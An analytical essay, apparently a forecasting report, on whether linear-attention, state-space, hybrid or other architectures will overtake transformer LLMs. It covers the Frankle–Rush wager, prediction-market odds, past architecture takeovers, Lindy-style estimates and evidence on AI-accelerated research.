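where x is the new token's content, a sets how much of the old summary survives, and b sets how much of the new token gets in. If a is always 0.9, a token's contribution shrinks to 12% of its original size after twenty steps. Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, works out a and b from the token itself. It can leave the summary almost untouched while it reads filler, then make room for a name.

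Linear attention reaches almost the same place from the other direction. It drops the exponential from the attention formula, which allows the sum to be rearranged:

Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ = q·S, where S = Σᵢ kᵢvᵢ

S is a table with one entry for each pairing of a number in the key with a number in the value. The model adds each new token to the table and then no longer needs that token's key and value. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer says the table in one recent model holds 16,384 running sums per head (128 × 128). Reading the table takes 16,384 multiplications, while an ordinary attention head at token 100,000 needs 12.8 million just to score the earlier keys.

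The saving makes recall less exact. Suppose each key has two numbers, each value has one, and a text gives three prices. Apples cost 5 and have the key (1, 0), pears cost 9 and have the key (0, 1), and plums cost 10 and have the key (0.6, 0.8). After apples and pears, S is (5, 9), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Plums add 6 to the first entry and 8 to the second, so S becomes (11, 17). The same query now returns 11, which is not one of the three prices. At most two keys of two numbers can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. With keys of 128 numbers, overlap becomes unavoidable after 128 tokens.

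Ordinary attention still has all three keys, and a longer query puts more of the weight on the best match. If the query is ten times as long, the three scores are 10, 0 and 6 (leaving out the division by √d). The exponential turns them into weights of about 98%, 0% and 2%, and the answer is 5.09. In the linear version, the same change only multiplies the wrong answer by ten.

Newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention use the table better. They look up what the table would return for the new key, then write in only the correction. They also let old contents fade, but a table of two numbers still cannot hold three unrelated prices.

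A running summary also has an advantage in tracking things that change. Suppose a story moves a coin between three cups thirty times. The summary can hold the coin's position and update it at each move, while a transformer has to work out the final position within a fixed number of layers, unless it writes out the steps. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) describes this kind of state tracking as a known theoretical weakness of pure transformers that recurrent layers reduce.

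Ai2, a non-profit research institute, checked which words its hybrid model, Olmo Hybrid, predicts better than a transformer does. The hybrid's advantage was largest on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on words that depend on following the story, such as pronouns that refer to a particular person. The advantage almost disappeared on words that repeat earlier text exactly. This fits the price example, since attention is best at exact copying.

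### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model starts with a row of blanks or noise and fills in or revises many positions on each pass, whereas an ordinary LLM adds one token at a time, in order. If the diffusion model finishes a 500-token answer in 50 passes, it needs a tenth as many passes as an ordinary LLM, but each pass has to process the whole answer.

A text diffusion model can use a transformer to make its passes, so diffusion mostly competes with next-token prediction, not with attention. If diffusion replaced next-token prediction by early 2028, LeCun's 2023 forecast would come true even if the new models were still transformers.

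### From Mamba to mixtures

Versions of attention that need less computation are almost as old as the transformer. The essayist Gwern compiled a long list of them and concluded that, as of mid-2023, none had replaced the standard design in more than a few niches. Gwern suggested that the list is so long because the problem probably has no cure, an idea borrowed from Chekhov's line about illnesses with many remedies.

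Albert Gu and Tri Dao released Mamba in December 2023. Kim (2026), in *Foundation Model Architectures 2026*, treats this as the end of a period in which nearly every large language model ran on the transformer, and lists Mamba 2 and Jamba among the designs that followed in 2024. But Jamba, which came out within months of Mamba, combined Mamba layers with attention layers.

IBM notes that the early Mamba models coped with very long texts but were weaker at few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples for the model to imitate. To imitate an example, a model has to look it up accurately. Anyone who expected in 2023 or 2024 that a model without attention would soon take the lead was wrong about the timing. The milder prediction, that a method needing less computation could do most of what attention does, has held up much better.

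### How much attention is left?

The table shows what some developers have done since. The figures for Granite and Qwen come from the companies' own pages.

| Model | Date | Layers with full attention | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 4.0-H-Tiny | October 2025 | 4 of 40 (10%) | Mamba-2 |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 62 of 62 | None |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 15 of 60 (25%) | Gated DeltaNet |
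| IBM Granite 4.1 8B | April 2026 | 40 of 40 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 24 (about a quarter) | Kimi Delta Attention |

A hybrid's attention layers still compare every token with every earlier one, so their computation grows with the square of the text's length. If a quarter of the layers use attention, there are a quarter as many comparisons, and the developer can double the length of the text with the same amount of attention computation. If a tenth of the layers use it, the text can be about three times as long. For the same memory, the text can be lengthened even more, because memory use grows only in proportion to length. In *IBM Granite 4.0*, Soule and Bergmann report a memory saving of over 70% for long inputs and several simultaneous users.

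They also say that most of Granite 4.0's improvement in accuracy came from better training methods and data. One small model in the range, Granite-4.0-Micro, supports this. IBM built it as a conventional transformer for software that couldn't yet run hybrids, and it also clearly beat the older and larger Granite 3.3 8B.

IBM then returned to an ordinary transformer, with no Mamba layers, for Granite 4.1, which it released on 29 April 2026 according to its model card, *granite-4.1-3b*. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* reports that the 8-billion-parameter version matches or beats the hybrid Granite 4.0-H-Small, which has 32 billion parameters and uses 9 billion for each token. IBM trained the new model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 22 trillion for the old one. It also changed the data and the later training, so the result doesn't prove that the Mamba layers were holding the old model back.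 It does suggest that they mattered less to the scores than the training did. The comparison leaves out the cost of running the models on long texts, which was Granite 4.0's main selling point.

The Chinese company MiniMax gave a much fuller account of its own return to full attention. Its earlier models mixed full attention with a linear kind called Lightning Attention, but M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrids had performed as well as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning. The team devised a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether the test would still be a good guide at a larger scale, or what other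 weaknesses the hybrid might have.

Sun also blames immature software. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding errors, and the usual methods for serving many users at low cost needed reworking. In theory, it starts to need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but a company gets that saving only after solving these problems.

MiniMax also tried a simpler way to save computation, in which some of the attention covers only recent text. It converted a partly trained model instead of starting from scratch, and performance fell noticeably as texts grew longer. Sun attributes this to the model's retrieval patterns, which had formed early in pretraining and which later training could hardly change. A hybrid designed that way from the start might have done better.

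Sun expected cheaper attention to win eventually, and MiniMax soon moved that way. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) describes a diagram that a MiniMax research lead posted in May 2026, which many took for a preview of the company's next model, M3. The diagram showed a 15.6-fold speedup in generating text at a length of a million tokens. The method is sparse attention, which processes each token using only a selection of earlier tokens. DeepSeek had already done something similar with its version 3.2, which learns which tokens to ignore, according to genfutures's *The Post-Transformer Era*. Sparse attention keeps the individual keys and values, so it avoids the blurred prices, but it can still fail by ignoring a token that matters.

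Alibaba's Qwen team went the other way. Its first big experiment with Gated DeltaNet, Qwen3-Next, was not very competitive. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, points out that it did worse than the smaller Qwen3 32B, but had trained on 15 trillion tokens to the smaller model's 36 trillion. The team then used the same three-to-one pattern in Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. In Qwen's own table of 40 language benchmarks, Qwen3.5 came first on four against GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and two other Chinese models. It scored 88.4 on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 92.4 for GPT-5.2. On one long-document test, where a hybrid might be expected to do well, it scored 63.2 against Gemini's 68.2. Qwen3.5 was a strong model somewhat behind the leaders, and it showed that such a hybrid could work at large scale.

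Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came closer. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that it uses full attention in every fourth layer through the 92nd, and also in the 93rd. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Like Granite 4.0, it has no separate signal for word order. Transformers usually need one because attention alone ignores order, whereas layers that process text in sequence capture order as they run. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Moonshot released an updated version, K3.1 Pro, in November.

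That is the strongest result so far for replacing most of a model's attention. But it doesn't show that a new architecture has overtaken the transformer, because K3 came out behind two models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced with better ones. The laboratories also haven't settled on a single replacement. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, every major Chinese lab has its own way of handling attention.

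### The Frankle–Rush wager

In or before 2022, Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on the first day of 2027. The wager's terms, a single sentence, appear in *Is attention all you need?*, a market on Manifold, where people trade predictions for play money.

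Rush explained his side in an October 2022 interview with the Stanford linguist Chris Potts (*Podcast episode*, Potts (2022)). He had been impressed by S4, a state-space model that Albert Gu worked on before Mamba. He had also just prepared a talk on five years of transformers and concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing important in the core design had changed.

Even so, he told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He called it a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing. Companies that train very large models have to plan years ahead, he said, so they avoid big changes even if a better architecture exists. He added that chip makers would build hardware to suit transformers, making other architectures even harder to try. MiniMax's trouble with immature software three years later is a good example of this difficulty.

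"Transformer-like" is the vaguest term. Potts asked whether a diffusion model would count as something different. Rush wasn't sure, and said he would have to talk to Frankle if it was mostly transformer blocks with a different training target. A Manifold trader reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks. Rush reportedly said they count as transformers if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids like Jamba, but only a fellow trader answered, saying they would probably count.

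IBM's descriptions of its Granite 4.0 design differ on whether it counts as a transformer. The model card for *granite-4.0-h-tiny* describes a "transformer architecture", though 36 of the model's 40 layers are Mamba-2. Kate Soule, who manages the Granite models, told IBM's magazine that the same design was "only partially transformer-based" and "a whole new type of architecture". Frankle could cite the model card to support his position, and Rush could cite Soule.

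The rest of the sentence has gaps too. It doesn't list the benchmarks or specify how to count those on which all the best models score close to 100%. It also relies on people knowing the winning model's architecture, which was more likely in 2022 than it is now.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a similar question about whether transformers will lead on most language benchmarks that day. The question opened in May 2024. Archived copies of both sites show how the estimates changed.

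| Site | Date | Chance that transformers keep the lead | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 20 October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Metaculus | 21 September 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Metaculus | 9 November 2026 | 98% | 20 |
| Manifold | 17 August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Manifold | 19 April 2026 | 64% | 129 |

The Metaculus figure had already reached 98% by 3 November 2025, so the last value may be up to a year old. Only twenty people made forecasts, and the question page seems to be unmaintained, since it still lists PaLM and Megatron, two models from around 2022, as the current leaders.

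The two sites were furthest apart in August 2025, when Metaculus was at 92% and Manifold was at 56%, a gap of 36 points between readings taken within three days of each other. In the latest figures the gap is 34 points.

Hybrids probably explain part of the gap. A smaller Manifold market, *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, explicitly doesn't count hybrids containing transformer parts as a loss for transformers. It gave a 16% chance of a loss in February 2026, with five traders, and 15% in April, with six. The April figure leaves transformers with 85%, compared with 64% on the wager the same day. Taken at face value, counting hybrids as transformers accounts for 21 points of the 34-point gap.

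That estimate is shaky because it comes from six people trading play money, and the question also covers images, video and time series and runs a year longer. Metaculus forecasters faced much the same ambiguity about hybrids and still gave 98%, though they may have interpreted "transformer" broadly.

Inattention is another possible cause. Anyone who bought Yes at 64% in April and turned out to be right would have made a 56% profit in under nine months, so traders who felt sure should have kept buying until the price rose, even for play money. But only three new people had joined since the previous August. One trader did explain selling a bet against transformers, saying that researchers would now put their effort into reinforcement learning instead of new architectures.

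Manifold's traders favoured transformers in a market with much clearer terms, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, run by the AI researcher Leo Gao. A modified transformer counted as a transformer. To win, a rival had to differ from the transformer at least as much as the transformer differs from the recurrent networks before it, and a result too close to call went to the transformer. The market had 70 traders and a price of 97% on 14 December 2025, and it closed on 2 January 2026. It should have resolved Yes on those terms, because no design that different had clearly taken the lead.

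A difference of four or five points on these sites probably means nothing, judging by an older Metaculus question. *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) asked whether "transformer derived" models would still be the best at language modelling in December 2025. The forecast rose from 85% in October 2024, with 61 forecasters, to 90% the following August and 94% on 3 November 2025, with 66 forecasters. On that last date, the question for 2027 stood at 98%. Forecasters therefore gave transformers a better chance of leading in fourteen months than in one, even though the word "derived" if anything makes the 2025 question easier to satisfy.

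Other markets draw the line in different places, so the same hybrid could count as a transformer in one market but not in another. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention, including linear attention, is the main way it moves information between tokens. By that rule Qwen3.5 is a transformer, because Gated DeltaNet is a kind of linear attention, but Granite 4.0 probably isn't. In Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, "a significant fusion" of a transformer with something else would count as a new architecture if the model were also much better in some important way. That market stood at 39% in September 2025 and 27% the following April, and it closes at the end of this month.

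### Before the wager resolves

The result depends on which kind of model leads on New Year's Day and on how Frankle and Rush read their own term.

| The leading models are | If hybrids are "Transformer-like" | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, including looped ones | Frankle wins | Frankle wins |
| Hybrids with some attention layers | Frankle wins | Rush wins |
| Models with no attention | Rush wins | Rush wins |

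No model without attention is known to be near the top of any broad ranking, which almost completely rules out the bottom row. The middle row requires a hybrid to be ahead on most tasks. Hybrids with public designs have come close but have not done it, and less than four weeks remain. Judging by what outsiders can check, Frankle wins however the two of them interpret the word, and 98% looks much more accurate than 64%.

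The remaining doubt comes from companies keeping their designs secret. OpenAI has not confirmed the reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, and outsiders don't know how many layers of Claude Fable 5.2 use full attention. If either model turned out to be three-quarters linear attention, like Kimi K3, the two professors would have to decide what "Transformer-like" means. If the companies never publish the designs, Frankle will probably win the bet, on the assumption that the models are transformers.

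## How often does a new architecture take over, and how fast?

An architecture has taken over a field when nearly all the best entries on the field's main benchmarks use it. This has clearly happened only twice in the past fifteen years, with deep convolutional networks in image recognition from 2012 and transformers in language processing from 2017. Each took over within about two years of its decisive result, but hardly anyone has picked the winner in advance. A rough calculation gives about a 25% chance that something as important as the transformer will arrive within three years, and perhaps a tenth of that chance for any one named design.

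### Two takeovers, stage by stage

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and applies the same weights at every position. A filter that has learned to detect a vertical edge in one corner can therefore detect one anywhere in the image. A 5 × 5 filter has only 25 weights, while a layer connecting every pixel of a 200 × 200 image to every point of an equally large output would need 1.6 billion.

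In 1989, Yann LeCun used gradient descent to train such a network to read handwritten postcodes, and banks later used the method to read cheques. For the next two decades, most vision researchers preferred to design features by hand, such as the pattern of edges around a corner, and used a learning program only for the final classification.

That changed with ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In autumn 2012 AlexNet, a deep convolutional network from the University of Toronto, won with an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up's was 26.2%. By 2014 nearly every competitive entry was a convolutional network, and the winner's error rate was 6.7%.

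The transformer had no such wait, as the June 2017 paper that introduced it reported a record on a standard test of English-to-German translation. In October 2018 Google's BERT, a transformer that learns by filling gaps in text, set records on eleven language tasks. By the middle of 2019 transformers held the top places on GLUE, then the main collection of language-understanding tests.

| Stage | Deep convolutional networks | Transformers |
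|---|---|---|
| First paper | 1989 | June 2017 |
| Decisive win on a mainstream benchmark | Autumn 2012 | June 2017 |
| Dominance in the field | 2014 | 2019 |
| Mass use | From 2013, in Google's photo search | 2019 in Google Search, 2022 in ChatGPT |
| From first paper to dominance | 25 years | 2 years |
| From decisive win to dominance | 2 years | 2 years |

The age of an idea is a poor guide to when it will take over. One of these designs got its big result after 23 years and the other on the day it was published, but both took the same time to go from that result to dominance. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, a design that is going to dominate by the end of 2029 needs a result like AlexNet's by about the end of 2027. None of today's rivals has had one. JEPA has won only on small tasks, and no hybrid with a public design has taken the lead.

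A challenger to LLMs also has to win in more fields than earlier challengers did. AlexNet only had to win at image recognition. The transformer began with translation and didn't seriously challenge convolutional networks on images until late 2020. Today the same few models lead in programming, mathematics and office work, so a new design could take over one field, as AlexNet and the transformer did, and still be far from overtaking LLMs in the broad sense.

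### Did anyone name the winner beforehand?

Some people did expect convolutional networks to succeed. LeCun and a few others backed neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues used other methods, although they don't seem to have predicted when neural networks would take over. The best-known dated bet from those years was against neural networks. In March 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, whose support vector machines became their main rival, bet Larry Jackel, a colleague at Bell Labs, a fancy dinner that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995.

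Vapnik lost the bet because some people were still using neural networks in 2005. He was partly right that they would become less popular, since much of the field had moved to methods like his by then, but seven years later AlexNet made his position look hopeless. LeCun, who witnessed the bet, used almost the same wording in 2023 when he predicted that nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive models five years later.

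Nobody could have named the transformer three years ahead, because researchers only began adding attention to translation networks in 2014. The closest anyone came to a successful forecast was a prediction by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who didn't name a design. On 1 January 2018 he predicted that AI's next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that someone had already written the key paper. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts this as correct. The transformer paper was six months old when he made the forecast, and LLMs won general acceptance in 2023, though ChatGPT came out a month before the earliest date he had given. He says he had no idea it would be LLMs and was lucky with the date.

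A strict scorer would also give the forecast less credit than it seems to deserve in retrospect. It was originally worded as a prediction about the next big thing "beyond deep learning", and LLMs are deep learning. Predicting that the key paper already existed was also fairly safe, since there were thousands of candidates and ideas usually take years to spread.

Brooks's method is still worth copying. He estimated separately how fast research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move, without picking a winner. That gave him a good idea of the timing, but an investor in 2018 could not have used it to choose which paper to back.

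In 2025 Brooks made another forecast, which runs to 1 January 2036. He expects several academic candidates for new kinds of "neuralish" computation, but no clear winner by then. He means systems that go well beyond the threshold units researchers had developed by 1960, such as the perceptron. Transformers, JEPA and Mamba all use descendants of those units, so JEPA could overtake LLMs next year without proving him wrong. He separately expects the LLMs of the coming decade to need a lot of machinery around them to keep them under control, which suggests he thinks people will still be using them.

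### A Lindy estimate

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb for predicting how long something will last from its age alone. If it has lasted T years, it will probably last about T more. In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected an equally revolutionary advance in about nine more years, and gave a 25% chance of one within three years.

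The post doesn't spell out the formula, but it is easy to derive. Let L be the total time between the transformer and its successor, and assume that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period. The fraction that has already passed, u = T/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The successor arrives within the next t years if L is less than T + t, which is the same as u being greater than T/(T + t). So

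P(successor within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

With T = 9, the chance that a successor appears is 1/10 = 10% within one year, 2/11 = 18% within two and 3/12 = 25% within three. It reaches 50% at nine years, as Lindy's law requires, then rises slowly to 75% at 27 years.

Alexander wanted to show that a new paradigm could come soon. He argues that even people who think AI can't reach human-level generality without one, and must therefore be far from it, should allow a 25% chance of the necessary breakthrough within three to five years. That is a fair use of the number, and a chance that high is a reason not to dismiss all talk of a successor as hype.

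The 25% covers every possible successor, including designs nobody has thought of yet, but people who predict a successor usually have a particular one in mind. The chance for a named candidate is 25% multiplied by its share of that total. No data give that share, so any figure is an assumption. One possible estimate is 10%, based on the two past winners. Three years before their decisive results, one had a name and advocates and the other did not exist, which suggests reserving half the probability for unknown designs. Splitting the other half equally among neurosymbolic AI, world models, state-space models and hybrids, small recurrent reasoners and cognitive architectures gives each a 10% share.

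| Assumed share | Within one year | Within two years | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 12.5% |

An advocate with good evidence can argue for a share above 10%, but the shares can't total more than 100%, so five designs can't each have half. Even a design that deserved half would have only a one-in-eight chance of taking over within three years.

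### How much weight can the 25% bear?

The formula doesn't deserve a great deal of weight, because it uses only the transformer's age and would have done badly in the recent past. In mid-2018, when the transformer was a year old, the formula would have given only a one-in-nine chance that nothing comparable would replace it by now. This test is slightly unfair, since people are interested in the transformer because it lasted. If we had tested the formula on a design that disappeared after a year, it would have looked too cautious about predicting replacement.

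The choice of starting point matters more. Astral Codex Ten lists several landmarks on the way to modern LLMs, and starting from each one leads to a different answer.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 60% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 5% |

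These are answers to different questions, because a successor to deep learning would be a much bigger event than another improvement in training. The transformer seems the right comparison for a new architecture, but others could reasonably count differently. Google Translate switched to an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, in late 2016, less than a year before the transformer paper. If that was a takeover, then takeovers are more common than the two in the table suggest, and some don't last long.

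The estimate is also about the invention of a new architecture, while most of the predictions are about one taking over. Suppose a new design produces its decisive result as soon as it appears, then needs two years to dominate. To dominate within three years, it would have to appear within the next year, and the chance of that is only 10%. Alexander thinks the delay would be shorter next time. He argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, and that the laboratories already have the computers. He is probably right about the computers, but MiniMax ran into other problems when it tried to replace most of its attention layers. The software was immature, and some weaknesses only showed up in large models. More computers would not have solved either problem quickly.

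On the other hand, the next dominant architecture may already have been published, as the convolutional network was 23 years before it took over. In that case, it makes more sense to measure the time between takeovers. Transformers came to dominate language processing about seven years ago, which gives a 3/(7 + 3), or 30%, chance of another takeover in the next three years. So 25% is a reasonable middle estimate, and anything from 10% to 30% is defensible on the same history.

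### Will AI speed up the search?

All of this assumes that research continues at its past pace. It may not, because AI now does a growing share of the work at the leading laboratories, including some of the work on designing the next models.

The most striking evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss is the average of −ln p on text the model has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, where p is the probability the model gave the correct next token. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or 40%, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

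*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI has made research seven times faster. The acceleration could also have happened without help from AI. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and used two years' worth of saved-up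 ideas and computing power at once. That would produce the same kink in the graph and fits OpenAI's own account fairly well. It would also mean that the recent pace can't last.

Loss is also a poor guide to how capable the finished model will be. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made this point in December when he published Anthropic's loss curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the difference in scores.

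Conversely, OpenAI's loss data break their trend while two broad indexes of ability do not, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use extra output.

Kaplan (2026) also wrote, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. According to IT之家, his colleague Sam McCandlish thinks this progress could speed up further as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. Better algorithms may include better architectures, but "algorithmic" also covers data, training recipes and reinforcement learning, and the gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how far a company can get with those alone.

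### How much faster?

The best estimate of the overall effect is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

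Reinforcement learning is a serious rival explanation here too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist has kept since 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, which could be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, arriving late. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but the public data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

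Suppose METR is right, and the search for new architectures also goes k times as fast from now on. Three years of research are then worth 3k years at the old pace, and the Lindy formula becomes

P = kt/(T + kt)

If k is 2 and T is 9, the chance within three years rises from 25% to 40%. METR's range for k, 1.3 to 3, gives a chance of 30% to 50%. Even a k of 7, the figure from OpenAI's loss curve, would give only 70%.

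A direct test by METR in July suggests that AI isn't yet speeding up this kind of invention much. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average of about 4% per step. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on one of the later records. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, most of it on ideas that fail. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

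Those models are already out of date, and the starting point left little room for improvement. AI agents have done better when there was more to improve. Dubach describes an experiment in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent modify his training code and run five-minute trials. The agent found about 20 improvements that carried over to larger models and cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. These improvements are useful, but they tune an existing design.

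An agent that relies on short trials might also fail to recognize a better architecture when it finds one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small models and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a method makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. A search based on five-minute runs would probably discard it. Such a search could just as easily keep a method that works well only in small models, as MiniMax found with its small hybrids. AI can produce ideas very cheaply, but finding out which of them work still requires expensive large runs. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

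OpenAI still thinks a sudden change is possible. After a single upgrade, its models went from producing few major mathematical results to producing a stream of them, and Pachocki writes that a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. The convolutional network, which took years to be widely adopted, is a good example. But mathematics is an optimistic comparison, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing a new architecture requires an expensive training run. OpenAI also reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, which is more than the public tests suggest.

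The public evidence is thin, but it suggests something closer to 25% than 40% for now, and one good result from a 2027 model could quickly change that. Faster research also helps today's LLMs, because most of the automated work goes into improving them, and this raises the score a new architecture has to beat. Scaling is working very well at the moment, and Astral Codex Ten argues that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while it does, and will try the proposals they already have only if it stops working.

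If AI does find the next architecture, the people backing today's candidates may not benefit. Dubach is fairly confident that humans won't design the next architecture alone. A search that turns up many new designs would raise the chance of a successor but leave a smaller share of that chance for JEPA, Mamba or any other named design. If the chance of a successor within three years rose to 40% while a named design's share fell from 10% to 6%, that design's chance would be 2.4%, almost unchanged.

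## Why do these forecasts tend to miss?

People who predict that another architecture will soon overtake LLMs usually start from a real weakness in LLMs, but they tend to underestimate how fast LLMs will improve and how much work it takes to replace them. Vague wording and the need to raise money help keep such forecasts coming back. Few of these predictions had both a date and a test, so nobody can measure how much each cause contributes. The evidence is strongest for the speed of LLM progress and the unreliability of small experiments, and weakest for the effect of fundraising.

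### A flaw in LLMs does not supply a successor or a date

Replacing LLMs would not necessarily fix their slow learning from experience, which is evidently a weakness of current AI in general. The newsletter Transformer fairly criticizes LLMs on this point. Its writer learned to drive in the 50 supervised hours Florida required, while an LLM that has memorized every book about driving still can't drive a car. But Waymo's driving system, which is not an LLM, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it may still drive in circles for no apparent reason.

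Most of the argument in a typical prediction is about a flaw in LLMs. Even if the flaw is real, the forecast comes true only if LLM developers can't fix it, the new design does fix it, the new design does nearly everything else as well as LLMs do, and all of this happens by the predicted date. If each of these four conditions has a 70% chance given the ones before it, which is generous, the forecast has a 0.7⁴ = 24% chance of coming true.

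Critics of LLMs also disagree about what LLMs lack. Some blame the architecture and others the training. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, while Marcus wants to combine insights from deep learning with something else. If ten critics split evenly among five successors and one of the five wins, eight critics will have named the wrong design, even if all ten were right about LLMs.

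### The target moves

A forecaster who compares a rival's future performance with today's LLMs is using the wrong opponent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the opponent improves. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that a model's capability depends on its training computation F like this:

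capability = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the developer's methods. They found that k was about 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. At that rate, the ln F needed to reach the same capability falls by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 each year, so the computation needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 5.9.

A sixfold gain in efficiency each year compounds to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 over three years. If a new design matches today's best LLM using the same amount of computation, LLM developers will need only 1/216 of that computation to get the same performance in three years. The new design will have to become 216 times as efficient to keep up.

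This excludes growth in spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Three years at that rate would multiply the gain by another 69, for a total of about 15,000. This total may overstate the role of size, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家.

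A rival architecture's efficiency lead doesn't last long, because LLMs keep improving. If LLMs become six times as efficient each year, they would take about 15 months to catch up with an unimproved rival that starts out ten times as efficient. If a laboratory spent two years turning that rival design into a product, LLMs would by then be 36 times as efficient as they are today.

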